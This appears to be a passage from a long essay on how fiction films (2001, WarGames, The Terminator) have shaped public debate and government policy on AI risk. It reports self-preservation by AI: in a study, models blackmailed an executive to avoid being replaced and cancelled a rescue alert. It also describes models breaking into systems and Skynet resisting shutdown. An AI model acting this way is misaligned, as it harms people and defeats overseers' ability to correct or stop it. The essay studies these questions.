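HAL learns about its replacement by reading lips and the models learn about theirs by reading email, in both cases from a conversation that people did not mean them to act on. Both then have at most a few hours and no legitimate way to stop the decision.

The motives of HAL and the models overlap less. In Clarke's account, HAL begins to fail because he has to lie, and the threat of disconnection comes later, as a result of his mistakes. The models had no orders to deceive anyone and had made no mistakes when Kyle decided to replace them. Like HAL, though, they had an assigned purpose that replacing them would interrupt. HAL also says he is afraid while Bowman is disconnecting him, and viewers are meant to believe him. A model can write that it wants to survive, but its training text includes many characters who say so, and the test can't show whether it feels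 anything. The test can show that removing both the threat and the conflict nearly eliminates the blackmail.

HAL and the models differ more in the power they had. HAL controls the doors, the pods and the air supply for five people who are hundreds of millions of miles from help. The models had an email account and knowledge of Kyle's affair. Blackmail works only if the victim gives in, and Kyle could have confessed to his wife and shut the model down anyway. HAL could cut off Bowman's air without his cooperation.

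HAL talks more than he needs to, but he never lectures Bowman on the obsolescence of mankind. Yudkowsky's claim that only film AIs make such speeches would therefore not count against him. The blackmail email doesn't refute the claim either, because a threat works only if the victim hears it. Both machines sound alike because they are formal and polite. HAL tells Bowman that he is sorry, and the message to Kyle is worded like a legal letter.

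In the film, HAL kills four people. Lynch and colleagues tested models in a very similar scenario, in which a fictional man named Kyle is trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him. The system automatically alerts the emergency services, but the model can cancel the alert, an ability meant for false alarms. If the model does nothing, Kyle will survive and replace it. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs. No real person was harmed, and the researchers reported that they had seen no evidence of agentic misalignment in real use.

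The researchers called this set-up extremely contrived, and few companies would connect their email assistant to a fire alarm. But people decide what to connect, in the office as on the spaceship. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a note for the law firm's business readers, drew that practical conclusion from the study and recommended structural, procedural and technical limits on what AI systems may do. Bowman survived because Discovery One had an emergency airlock that he could open by hand.

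## WarGames and other films that moved governments

At the start of *WarGames* (1983), the American military gives up the kind of manual control that saves Bowman in *2001*. Many of the officers in charge of nuclear missiles fail to turn their keys in a surprise drill, so the government replaces them with a computer that constantly simulates nuclear wars. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, has his home computer dial every telephone number in a Californian town, and one call reaches the military computer. He gets in with the password "Joshua" and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer then displays a Soviet attack on the screens at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. After David hangs up, the computer keeps playing and starts searching for the real launch codes.

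The computer in *WarGames* is trying to win a game that a boy started by accident, and its makers have connected it to real missiles. It has no malice toward anyone, which makes the film closer to the serious arguments about misalignment than a story about a vengeful robot would be. But officials in Washington responded to the boy's hacking, and the film's portrayal of AI had almost no effect on policy.

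### How the writers checked their plot

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote the film, had heard from a hacker friend about "demon-dialing". *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) describes the technique, in which a modem calls each number in an area code, lets it ring twice and records the numbers where another modem answers. The writers doubted that this would work on NORAD because they assumed the military kept its computers off the public telephone network.

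Lasker lived a few blocks from the RAND Corporation think tank. Willis Ware had headed its computer science department and helped design the software for the real NORAD computer. He told the screenwriters not to worry, because although outsiders weren't supposed to have access, some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. Ware had published a warning about networked computers in April 1967, and by Kaplan's account the government had ignored it.

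The writers also had a source for the part about automation. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls a drink with General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander. Hartinger complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to get humans "out of the loop" to speed everything up, and mentioned that there had been false alarms. In one that closely resembled the film, in November 1979, a training scenario appeared on NORAD's live screens as a large Soviet attack, and officers had to check it against radar and satellite data.

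### The president's question

When Lasker was a boy, his parents used to have the Reagans to dinner. He told MEL Magazine that he used the connection to arrange a screening at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after the film opened. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, remembers that Nancy Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking whether it could really happen. The president's doctor replied that he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which David uses the ring from a soda can to work a payphone.

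The following Wednesday, President Reagan met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards, described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

That is Kaplan's version, based on interviews and Reagan Library papers, which he also tells in his book *Dark Territory* (2016). The answer came from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham was an old friend of Ware, the film's adviser, so his view was hardly independent of Ware's. But he had better evidence than the film, because he knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and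 he reasoned that the Soviets and Chinese could learn to do the same.

### From the question to the directive

Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies that led, fifteen months later, to NSDD-145, a directive on computer security. The surviving documents fit his dates but also point to other causes.

According to a CIA official's note of 7 September 1983, attached to an early draft called *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the screening, and worked from a draft by the NSA. The official noticed that the draft now covered computers, which changed its scope significantly. One would expect that change if the film had mattered,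 but the note doesn't mention the film or Vessey's inquiry.

The government was already revising its policy in this area. *National Security Decision Directive-97 (NSDD-97), National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983) is dated 13 June, only nine days after the screening and before Vessey had given his answer. When reporters learned about NSDD-145 the next year, they heard that espionage had prompted it. According to The Harvard Crimson (1984), Reagan had acted on intelligence that the Soviet Union and others were eavesdropping to gather information about the space shuttle and other programmes.

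WarGames probably hastened a policy revision that would have come anyway, and it may have helped get computers included. The stronger claim, that the policy would not have existed without the film, depends on what Kaplan's interviewees remembered.

Kaplan also exaggerates the directive Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. He writes that it put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, "government, business and personal". The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) made the NSA's director "national manager" for the security of government systems. Officials were to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies. The director needed another department's permission to inspect its facilities.

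The NSA's new role still worried people inside the government. *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, a CIA analysis of the draft, questioned whether the NSA could properly handle all dealings with private institutions on security. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving such a role to an agency that could not legally spy on Americans, and Kaplan credits him with the law that overrode the directive. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, thought the directive already served much of the bill's purpose, according to its summary of its testimony on the legislation, *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987).

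The directive's main committee did form, contrary to MEL Magazine's claim that privacy concerns prevented it. The Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) shows the new system operating two years later, and a letter from the National Security Council (1992) confirms that the president signed a revised directive in July 1990.

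### What Congress made of the film

In September and October 1983, the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials held three days of hearings on computer security, and its members watched a clip from *WarGames*. The subcommittee's report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), said the clip illustrated "the relative ease" with which an unauthorised user could get into a computer.

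Their first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old from a group of Wisconsin hackers called the 414s. The group had broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons. They got in with a standard password, which the manufacturer printed in its manual and nobody at Los Alamos had changed. They then created an account so that they could come back, and named it "Joshua" after the password in the film. Patrick told a congressman that he first questioned the ethics of all this "once the FBI knocked at my door."

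The subcommittee found that, despite all the media attention to hackers, the greatest threat came from people with authorised access, not from teenagers like the 414s, who had made the film look prophetic. Ware, who had reassured the screenwriters, testified that insiders had committed the great majority of the computer crimes in one large collection of cases. Another witness listed a bank embezzlement of $21.3 million and an inventory fraud of $67 million. Fraud by employees accounted for more of the losses than the kind of hacking shown in the film.

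In 1984 Congress passed the first federal law against hacking, which it expanded two years later into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that *WarGames* was "a critical part of the dialogue" and that lawmakers even described it as realistic. But Congress was already considering a computer crime bill more than eight months before the film opened. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on the bill held on 23 September 1982.

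The film gave the bill's supporters a well-known example. *Is this a game, or is it real?* cites research by Stephanie Schulte, who calls the reaction to the film a "media panic" and says that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could happen. The Pentagon would therefore have had to find an answer even if Reagan had not seen the film.

The social scientist David Kirby calls this "The WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that scientists often advise on films in the hope of frightening the public into supporting their cause. The virologist Ian Lipkin worked on *Contagion* (2011) partly for that reason. Kirby also thinks that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) made it easier to discuss asteroid strikes seriously and led to public hearings. Congress had already held a hearing on asteroids in 1993, so here too the films seem to have helped a cause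 that was under way.

### What the film made up

*WarGames* was right that outsiders could reach sensitive computers by telephone and that the military felt pressure to automate decisions about nuclear war. In its less realistic ending, David gets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game is a draw. The computer then simulates one nuclear war after another, finds that nobody wins those either, and stops. The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* calls the computer's conclusion, "The only winning move is not to play," the film's most memorable line.

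A computer can work out that noughts and crosses is a draw between careful players. There are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and a machine from 1983 could check them all. But that result has no bearing on nuclear war. A program that plans wars looks for the best outcome according to a score its programmers chose. If they count the side with more surviving cities as the winner, the program will find many wars it can win. If they count any nuclear exchange as a defeat, it will avoid one whether or not it has played noughts and crosses. The machine in the film discovers for itself that nuclear war can't be won, but its designers would have had to build that conclusion into the score.

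The search for the launch code is invented too. The computer finds the ten characters one at a time, which builds suspense. If a lock confirmed each correct letter or digit separately, a thief would need at most 36 × 10 = 360 guesses. A well-designed lock accepts or rejects only the whole code, which leaves 36¹⁰ possibilities, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Patrick told the subcommittee that a computer might take more than ten years to find a long unknown password.

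David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, believes the film led both superpowers to put more people in charge of their weapons, but he offered MEL Magazine no evidence. The published text of NSDD-145 covers interception, unauthorised access and who sets security standards, but has no rule about whether a computer may launch a missile.

### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later, President Biden also watched a film at Camp David about a dangerous computer. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a sentient AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023) that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

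A headline saying that the film inspired the executive order would overstate what Reed said. The same report, as carried by PBS, describes two meetings of Biden's science advisers and two of his cabinet about AI. Biden had also seen fake AI pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. These systems were real, and they were alarming without the film. Reed's account doesn't mention Biden asking a question like the one Reagan asked Vessey, so we don't know whether he asked anyone if an AI could do what the Entity does.

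Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) explains that it made large AI developers and cloud providers share their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it just under fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days after that, he ordered a review of what agencies had done under it.

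### Weapons that exist only in films

Films can also persuade officials to believe in machines that nobody has built. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) collects examples from the American military. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the armed forces, discussed a "Terminator conundrum", his term for the problem of knowing what is in the mind of a machine that can kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators".

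Work's question resembles Reagan's, but it skips a step. Reagan asked whether the thing could happen, while Work's wording takes it for granted that somebody could build a Terminator and asks what to do next. Reynolds worries that such talk encourages an arms race and creates inflated expectations. He also thinks it draws attention away from duller systems already in use, such as software that sorts data and helps to choose targets. (Campaigners against autonomous weapons use the same films for the opposite purpose.)

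His evidence is mostly about how officials talk. A general may mention *The Terminator* because his audience has seen it, and none of the quotations shows that a film caused the Pentagon to buy anything. Dismissing something as science fiction can also be a mistake. General John Shanahan complained to Congress that people who hadn't used military AI dismissed it as science fiction when it already worked.

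Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles is a more expensive example. He called on scientists to develop it in a speech in March 1983, less than three months before he saw *WarGames*. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) traces the plan to a council of authors and aerospace experts, led by the science fiction writers Jerry Pournelle and Larry Niven. Reagan took some of the speech's language from the council's reports and hardly consulted his own experts. One White House technical adviser recalled that the idea was "content-free" and amounted to telling scientists to "go invent something".

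Some people trace the idea for the shield further back, to *Murder in the Air* (1940), in which Reagan played a secret agent guarding a death ray. This connection is a guess, and Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's views on nuclear weapons at all. The council's influence is easier to believe because its members wrote reports that Reagan used. But two other science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, criticised the plan as technically impossible.

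The government spent billions of dollars on the missile shield and got very little that could stop a missile. Reagan had asked whether the story in *WarGames* was possible, and Vessey took the question to someone who knew how governments broke into computers. But Reagan announced the shield before experts had established whether it could work. David Parnas, a computer scientist on the programme's computing panel, resigned in 1985 because he had concluded that nobody could make its software trustworthy enough.

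## The Terminator as the standard comparison for AI risk

General Selva could use the phrase "Terminator conundrum" because everyone in his audience knew what a Terminator was. James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) have given most people their picture of a hostile AI, and people who dismiss a warning as "Hollywood" are likely to mention them. The AI in these films, a military system called Skynet, never speaks and hardly appears. Audiences learn what it did, and why, from a few lines of dialogue that people on both sides of the argument tend to misremember.

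### Skynet in the first two films

The first film opens in the ruins of Los Angeles in 2029, with humanity close to extinction. *20 Interesting Facts About The Terminator* (Jones, 2022) notes that Cameron drew on pictures of the Warsaw ghetto under Nazi occupation for these scenes. The machines send a cyborg back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, whose future son will lead the human resistance. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her, and he tells her how the war began. Skynet was a network of defence computers, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". It grew intelligent, saw all people, including those on its own side, as a threat, and chose extermination "in a microsecond".

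In the sequel, a company called Cyberdyne supplies computers for American stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and with a perfect record. Because of this record, the government funds Skynet and removes human decisions from strategic defence. The system goes online on 4 August 1997, learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America.

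That is the cleverest thing Skynet does in either film, and it answers Rich Lowry's question about means, since the government had already connected Skynet to the missiles. Cameron's sequel treats the catastrophe as something people can prevent, and its heroes persuade Miles Dyson, the engineer who would have invented Skynet, to help them destroy his research.

### How the Terminator got into the news

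In the spring of 2014 cinemas were showing a different film, *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a dying scientist whose wife and friend copy his mind into a computer. On 1 May the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article about it in The Independent. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", and that doing so could be "our worst mistake in history".

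They used the film only to introduce their argument that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, and that such a machine could go on to improve its own design, as I. J. Good had suggested. They wrote that if aliens told us they would arrive in a few decades, we would hardly just ask the aliens to call when they got here and leave the lights on for them. The argument from physics is sound, but it shows only that such machines are possible. It doesn't establish when they would be built or give any reason to think that they would be hostile.

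Newspapers reported Hawking's warnings as predictions about robots. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded that year, complained about this on its introductory page on AI risk. It cites the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" and says many AI researchers roll their eyes at it. Such articles usually showed an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. The institute says that picture combines three mistakes, about consciousness, evil and robots.

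It answers each of them with a small example. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing, whether or not it feels anything. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric scheme will flood an anthill without hating ants. And a very intelligent AI wouldn't need a metal body, because it could move money and pay or manipulate people over an internet connection. (In 2017 the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny armed drones. People control those drones, so it wasn't quite contradicting itself, but it had learned what a picture of an armed robot can do.)

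Others who worried about AI were just as irritated. In a 2018 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article. In March 2021, the podcast host Matt Yglesias played a clip from the second *Terminator* film and asked his guest Kelsey Piper, a journalist who takes AI risk seriously, "is that for real?" Piper replied that AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*, and that stories in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on it.

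The complaint matters in practice because readers who misunderstand the warning can dismiss it for the wrong reasons. If they think it is about hatred, the fact that software doesn't hate anybody seems to refute it. If they think it is about robots with guns, they will feel safe as long as nobody arms a robot.

### The monkey's paw and the paperclips

People who reject Skynet usually offer another story in its place, and one of the oldest is "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, returned to it several times. In the story, a couple get a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the husband wishes for £200. A man from their son's factory then tells them that the machinery has killed their son, and that the firm admits no liability but will give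 them £200. The mother makes her husband wish their son alive again. When something knocks at the door in the night, he uses the last wish to send it away.

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained that magic is dangerous because it is literal-minded. It grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected the same of machines that learn. A machine that trains on war games will pursue victory as its programmers define it, even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the definition includes that side's survival. The computer in *WarGames* would have posed this problem if the plot had not made it reject war after playing noughts and crosses.

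Wiener supported the fable with a real example. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he pointed to Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat Samuel. This showed that a machine could outdo its designer at the task he gave it. Wiener added that machines work so much faster than we do that we may not see a problem until it is too late to intervene. In that case, he wrote, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really want.

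The favourite comparison today is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom introduced in a 2003 paper. It is a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips. Asking it for fewer doesn't help unless its goal also penalises the means it uses. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it is 99.999% sure, another thousand cameras might raise that to 99.9999%. Because nothing else appears in its goal, it would use up any amount of forest or farmland for that tiny gain.

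Bostrom's scenario and "The Monkey's Paw" are both invented, as Skynet is, and neither describes a real machine. But a reader can change Bostrom's assumptions and check whether the conclusion still follows, which isn't possible with the films or with "The Monkey's Paw", where the son dies because Jacobs chose to write it that way. If the goal in Bostrom's scenario includes a penalty for using resources, the cameras are no longer worth building, so the argument depends on there being no such penalty. The reader can then ask whether real training produces machines with a single goal and no competing considerations, and today's language models don't look much like that.

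The fables can also mislead, because they suggest that the danger lies in careless wording and that more careful wording could fix it. Jacobs's couple receive the £200 they wished for, so their story leaves out the case in which a machine understands the request perfectly but pursues something else.

### How fair the comparison is

The pseudonymous writer skluug, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, thinks the experts have been unfair to *The Terminator*. skluug, who claims no relevant expertise, argues that AI is worth worrying about because we may build AI more powerful than we are, and it may not share our goals. The films have the same premise, so on this view the honest answer to Yglesias would have been yes, leaving aside the time travel.

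The dialogue supports skluug's claim that Skynet does not act out of hatred. Reese says Skynet set out to exterminate people because it saw them as a threat, and in the sequel it attacks when people try to switch it off. Neither speech mentions the "deep loathing" that Piper ascribes to the robots. Skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine tells its prisoner that humans resemble a plague.

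But the film's imagery better explains why viewers mistakenly think Skynet hates us. Cameron modelled his future on a genocide driven by hatred. He gave the machines skulls for faces and had them burn numbers into their prisoners' arms. Newspapers print these images, and viewers who see hatred in them have understood them correctly, even if they have misremembered a line.

skluug also goes too far in calling the plot one of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find it useful to survive and gain power. For that, Skynet would need a goal that its survival serves, and neither film gives it one. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important to jeopardise. Skynet simply fights for its life, as an animal would, so the films leave out the step in the argument that people find hardest to accept, which is why a machine with no instinct for survival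 would care about being switched off.

The critics have a point about consciousness. "Self-aware at 2:14 a.m." suggests that a machine is safe until it becomes conscious. The phrase is accurate in a narrower sense, because a system can't protect itself without some representation of itself as a thing that people can turn off. The models in Anthropic's blackmail test got that representation from reading their email, without needing to feel anything or suddenly become conscious.

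The robots matter less than the posters suggest, because Skynet kills three billion people before it has any, using missiles it was entrusted with. How it gets that power is the most believable part of either film. A system does a dangerous job well, and people trust it with a bigger one, until nobody is left who could overrule it. General Hartinger was complaining about pressure in that direction before Cameron's first film came out.

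In the film, humans have won the war by 2029, which is why Skynet resorts to a time machine. People who fear superintelligence don't expect a resistance to beat it with rifles. skluug grants this, but replies that the real risk would then be "worse than Terminator", and that a film in which humans stood no chance wouldn't get made. Bostrom's good-story bias predicts this too. skluug's reply is a slightly odd defence of the comparison, though, because a person who takes the film as a guide will expect humanity to get a second chance.

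The films are also wrong about speed, at least so far. Skynet starts a nuclear war 25 days after going online, without warning. Real systems have improved over years and have misbehaved in public, which gives people a chance to react.

Some of the serious scenarios look nothing like *The Terminator*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described two in a 2019 post called "What failure looks like". In one, people train AI systems to hit targets they can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, which the systems can achieve without making anyone safer. People lose control of society's direction without any armed attack by machines. In the other, systems that seek influence take over during a crisis. The journalist Dylan Matthews summarised both for Vox, under a headline describing the disaster as "creepier" than the film, and took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano corrected him, saying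 that control of the military was a central example of influence. Matthews, who evidently wrote one of the replies to skluug's essay, admitted there that he hadn't seen *Terminator* in a while.

The Terminator comparison fits arguments in which a single powerful system resists being shut down, but not Christiano's first scenario or Kulveit and colleagues' account of people losing influence because they are no longer needed.

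skluug's remaining point is about honesty. The writer thinks experts deny the likeness because the film seems silly and they don't want to seem silly too. But people find it silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it, and that is what the experts go on to describe. An audience that hears "it's nothing like *Terminator*", followed by an account of machines killing everyone, will wonder what it has missed. That is a good argument against evasive answers. It is no argument that the danger is real, and skluug slips when claiming that people write stories about AI turning on us "because, in the future, AI might turn on humanity". People also write a great many stories about vampires.

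### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, gives his reasons more carefully than most reports did. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

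Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

Coxon embraced the comparison that Piper and Yudkowsky had tried to get rid of. He told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". The remark attracts attention because he had worked inside two leading companies. That experience makes him a good witness to how those companies behave and what their staff believe, but it doesn't show how a machine would kill everyone. When CNN asked him how that might happen, he pointed to the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face.

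Ball was unimpressed. He wrote that the interviewer should have answered, "That's all you've got?" and complained that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at his number. Both are fair questions. Hubinger offered 10% as a personal belief, and events will barely test it. His estimate implies a 90% chance that we will all still be here in ten years, compared with 100% if the risk is zero. Someone who began evenly divided between these two views, and then lived through ten years without a catastrophe, should still give Hubinger's a 47% chance of being correct. The estimate therefore has to be judged by the reasoning and the smaller incidents behind it.

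In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet" and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

President Trump replied two days later in six posts. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the hoax was that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Amodei had written about software and the internet, but Trump responded as if he had described the robots in the film. This is the harm the Future of Life Institute had complained of, because marching robots are much easier to laugh at than an attack that had already happened in July.

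Trump gives the plainest version of the Hollywood objection, that the outcome is absurd and therefore false. He compared the warnings to those about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia, which shows what he thinks of the people giving them. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) also reports other reasons he gave. He wrote that only China would be happy about limits on American AI, and he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The point about China is a reason not to slow down alone, whether or not the danger is real. The point about bankruptcy weakens his case, because industry leaders are less likely to have invented the danger for profit if the rules would ruin their companies. He also said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially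 bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the risk a hoax.

His vice president, JD Vance, took a different line the same week. On the All-In Podcast, as quoted in Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), he accused the companies of saying "we've built Frankenstein" and then asking for a world government to deal with it. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. Vance uses the story to assign blame, rather than to dismiss the risk as Hollywood fiction. He takes the danger seriously enough to want defences against it, and he says Amodei is sincere and not angling for convenient regulation.

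The comparison suits Vance's purpose. In Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist, and the misery comes from his refusal to take responsibility for what he made. But the novel also shows the limits of Vance's advice, because Frankenstein does stop. He tears up a second creature before finishing it, and the first one murders his friend and his bride. Vance's separate answer to that problem is to give companies tools to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models. He said companies were asking for such tools and being refused. The complaint is concrete, but a program that finds security holes so people can fix them also helps people break in, so giving it to everyone who asks would help some attackers.

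His call to stop faces the problem Coxon raised about competitors, and the robots' buyers in *R.U.R.* faced a similar one. Altman had said the companies needed the government's help for "international coordination". Vance told the companies to look inward, and Trump said America must not lose the race.

Steven Greenhut mentions *The Terminator* throughout his column for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, but he doesn't argue that warnings about AI are false because they resemble the film. He finds some of them unsettling. He tells readers to "chill" on the grounds that every technology has good and bad effects, that legislatures which struggle to modernise the motor vehicle department's computers can't control systems their own makers don't understand, and that regulation protects big companies from small ones. These are reasons to doubt regulation as a remedy,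 and it would hardly be reassuring if nobody could control the systems.

Greenhut is less careful with the films. He recalls that in *Terminator* there was no single plug to pull, that a new system called Legion replaced the old one, and that the rise of AI was inevitable. The missing plug comes from the third film (2003) and Legion from the sixth (2019), while in the second the heroes prevent the rise of AI by blowing up an office. Greenhut had just complained about an AI agent that stuck to a false statement about a book after he said he was its author. He still asked an AI agent how AI might really end the world, and it suggested engineered diseases, attacks on infrastructure, manipulation and, as in *Terminator*, nuclear war.

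Ball gives the most reasons of any sceptic. He calls the warnings "apocalyptic fantasies", but his case doesn't depend on their resemblance to films, and he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He argues partly that the warnings are a distraction, and he also objects to the language used to describe AI. A report that OpenAI commissioned on the July attack called AI agents "coordinators" and "recruiters" running "workstreams", and the linguist Brigitte Nerlich pointed out that it never described the company as the investigator in charge, with its own norms and ethics. Ball thinks this kind of writing frees the engineers from responsibility. Although he and Vance probably agree on little else, Vance makes the same point.

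Ball also says that the models were never out of control, because their operators could have switched them off at any time "had they been paying attention". That condition weakens his claim considerably. By his own account, OpenAI's operators had a working off switch but weren't watching, whereas Skynet's operators noticed the problem within minutes and tried to shut it down.

In his October essay, Ball argues that the best answer to Coxon and Hubinger is to challenge the framing rather than the probabilities. He writes that the industry has taught us to treat its own staff as the experts on whether its products will kill us. He is right that skill at building language models doesn't make someone an authority on extinction, but the staff could still be correct about the risk. The Los Alamos physicists were also assessing their own bomb when they correctly calculated that it wouldn't ignite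 the atmosphere.

By 20 September Rivers and colleagues at NPR were reviewing the long history of killer AI in cinema, under a summary saying that those films "feel more real than ever". After the events of the previous fortnight, they no doubt do. But film-makers have imagined machines that rebel from fear, pride, logic, loneliness and bad instructions, using missiles, robots, viruses and locked doors, so whatever goes wrong with AI, somebody will be able to find an earlier film that resembles it.

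## What catastrophe stories do to audiences

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) makes the best-known case that such films do harm. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, produced it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, after four workshops on how people in the English-speaking West talk about AI. More than 150 people took part, including computer scientists, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. They concluded that popular stories concentrate on humanoid machines and on extreme hopes and fears, and so give the public a distorted idea of the real technology.

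### The Royal Society's complaint

Most people know little about how AI works, so they form their expectations from products they use and stories they hear. The Royal Society feared that frightening stories would draw public debate towards implausible robots and away from existing problems, such as biased software, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. Those problems are harder to turn into a good plot. People might also refuse useful technology, and politicians who believed the stories, or whose voters did, might spend time regulating something that didn't need it. Exaggerated hopes could also do damage by attracting research money to whatever field was in fashion.

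The same stories recur, partly for commercial reasons. Studios approve films that resemble earlier successes, and hurried newspaper editors pick pictures that readers will recognise, which in Britain are often of the Terminator.

The Society didn't think fear was always harmful. Some people at the workshop on earlier technologies said that frightening ideas about nuclear power had helped make safety part of the industry's culture. The Society also thought that controlling stories about AI was neither possible nor desirable. It made three suggestions that are sensible even if the films do no harm: scientists should be open about what they don't know, a wider range of people should write about AI, including its everyday uses, and researchers and the public should have more chances to talk to each other.

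The workshop participants couldn't settle whether catastrophe stories affect audiences, because they discussed audiences without testing any. The Society acknowledged the gap and listed research that might fill it, including studies of how media coverage relates to public opinion.

Its most memorable example contrasts Britain with Japan. Britons picture the Terminator, while the Japanese are more likely to picture Doraemon, "a podgy, friendly, blue robot cat", and their stories more often present robots as friends or tools. Yet the Japanese are unusually pessimistic about AI. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, they were slightly less pessimistic in 2025 than in 2022 but still had little confidence that AI would improve their lives, unlike people in China and, in some respects, South Korea. Japan differs from its neighbours in more than its stories, and people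 can doubt that AI will improve their lives without expecting it to kill them. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that a country's robot stories determine how its people feel about AI.

### What surveys can and can't show

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two members of the Royal Society project, also wrote *Scary Robots* (2019) with Coughlan. It surveyed 1,078 people and weighted the answers to represent the United Kingdom. The 85% who had heard of AI read eight short claims about it, four hopes and four fears. They said which claims they had come across before, then rated each from 1 to 10 for how they felt about it and how likely it was. The table counts feeling ratings of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement, and likelihood ratings of 8 to 10 as "likely".

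| Claim about AI | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
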